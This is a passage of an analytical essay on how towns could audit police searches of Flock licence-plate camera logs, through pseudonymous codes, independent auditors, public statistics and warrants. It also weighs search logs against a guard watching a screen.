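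An agency has the least information about searches that outside officers run on its cameras. In December 2025, Flock removed plates, vehicle details, officers' names and the open-text reason from network logs. It had a serious reason, because a few police departments had released unredacted logs that exposed the targets of millions of searches, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. One file listed more than 700,000 searches from June 2025, with the officer, plate and often the reason. But Flock withheld the details from police departments as well as the public, so a town can no longer see whether an outside officer has looked up the same plate 40 times on its cameras.

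Replacing each name and plate with a code would preserve the pattern, because the same officer would always have the same code. Only the auditor could look up who it was. Flock used such codes in its public logs but dropped them after HaveIBeenFlocked worked out officers' names from them. Codes are therefore suitable for logs given to an auditor with a duty of confidentiality, but not for a file that anyone can download.

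The best auditor is one who doesn't report to the police chief, such as a city auditor or inspector general, and has direct access to the full log, including names. For searches between agencies, a state body could hold the key to the codes. Towns have good reason to want independent audits. Officials in Mountain View, California, found that more than 250 outside agencies had run an estimated 600,000 searches of its data without permission, according to Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results*. The city shut down its 30 cameras in February 2026.

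The public needs some access too, because outsiders made most of the discoveries described in this section. The town could publish the number of searches of each type, the number the auditor checked, and what happened to anyone who broke the rules. It should also let journalists and researchers request the prompts with personal details removed. In 2025, according to Thomas, Flock gave agencies the option to leave both the reason and the case number out of their public logs, which leaves outsiders little to examine when an agency uses it.

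Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, rejects this whole approach. He told Rankin and Lauer that judges, not police officers, should decide who may be searched for, by issuing warrants. A warrant has the great advantage of coming before any harm, but requiring one would delay the search for a missing person with dementia unless the law made an exception for emergencies. If it did, someone would have to audit the searches made under that exception.

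### Comparing a log with a guard at a screen

One argument for text search in the risk assessment was that software can log each query, which should make searches easier to hold to account than human viewing. The findings above support this argument. The EFF could not have discovered a pattern across 80 agencies by asking guards what they remembered, and Savannah might not have found its six employees without logs.

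But a record of searches helps only if someone reads it. The EFF obtained data on more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies, far more than a small team could review by hand. The searches with ethnic slurs stayed in the logs for months before an outside group requested them. An officer can also type a query alone in a car, without the colleagues who might notice someone misusing recordings in a shared control room.

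Text search also makes misuse much easier, so a town could catch a larger share of misuse than before and still have more misuse overall. If the town randomly checks 200 of its 50,000 searches, a single abusive search has a 99.6 per cent chance of not being checked.

The log also covers only part of what the user does. An officer who opens a clip may notice a neighbour, a licence plate or a couple holding hands, just as a guard watching video would. Flock's search logs have no column for the clips an officer opened, so an auditor would know that the officer searched for a green coat, but not who else the officer watched.
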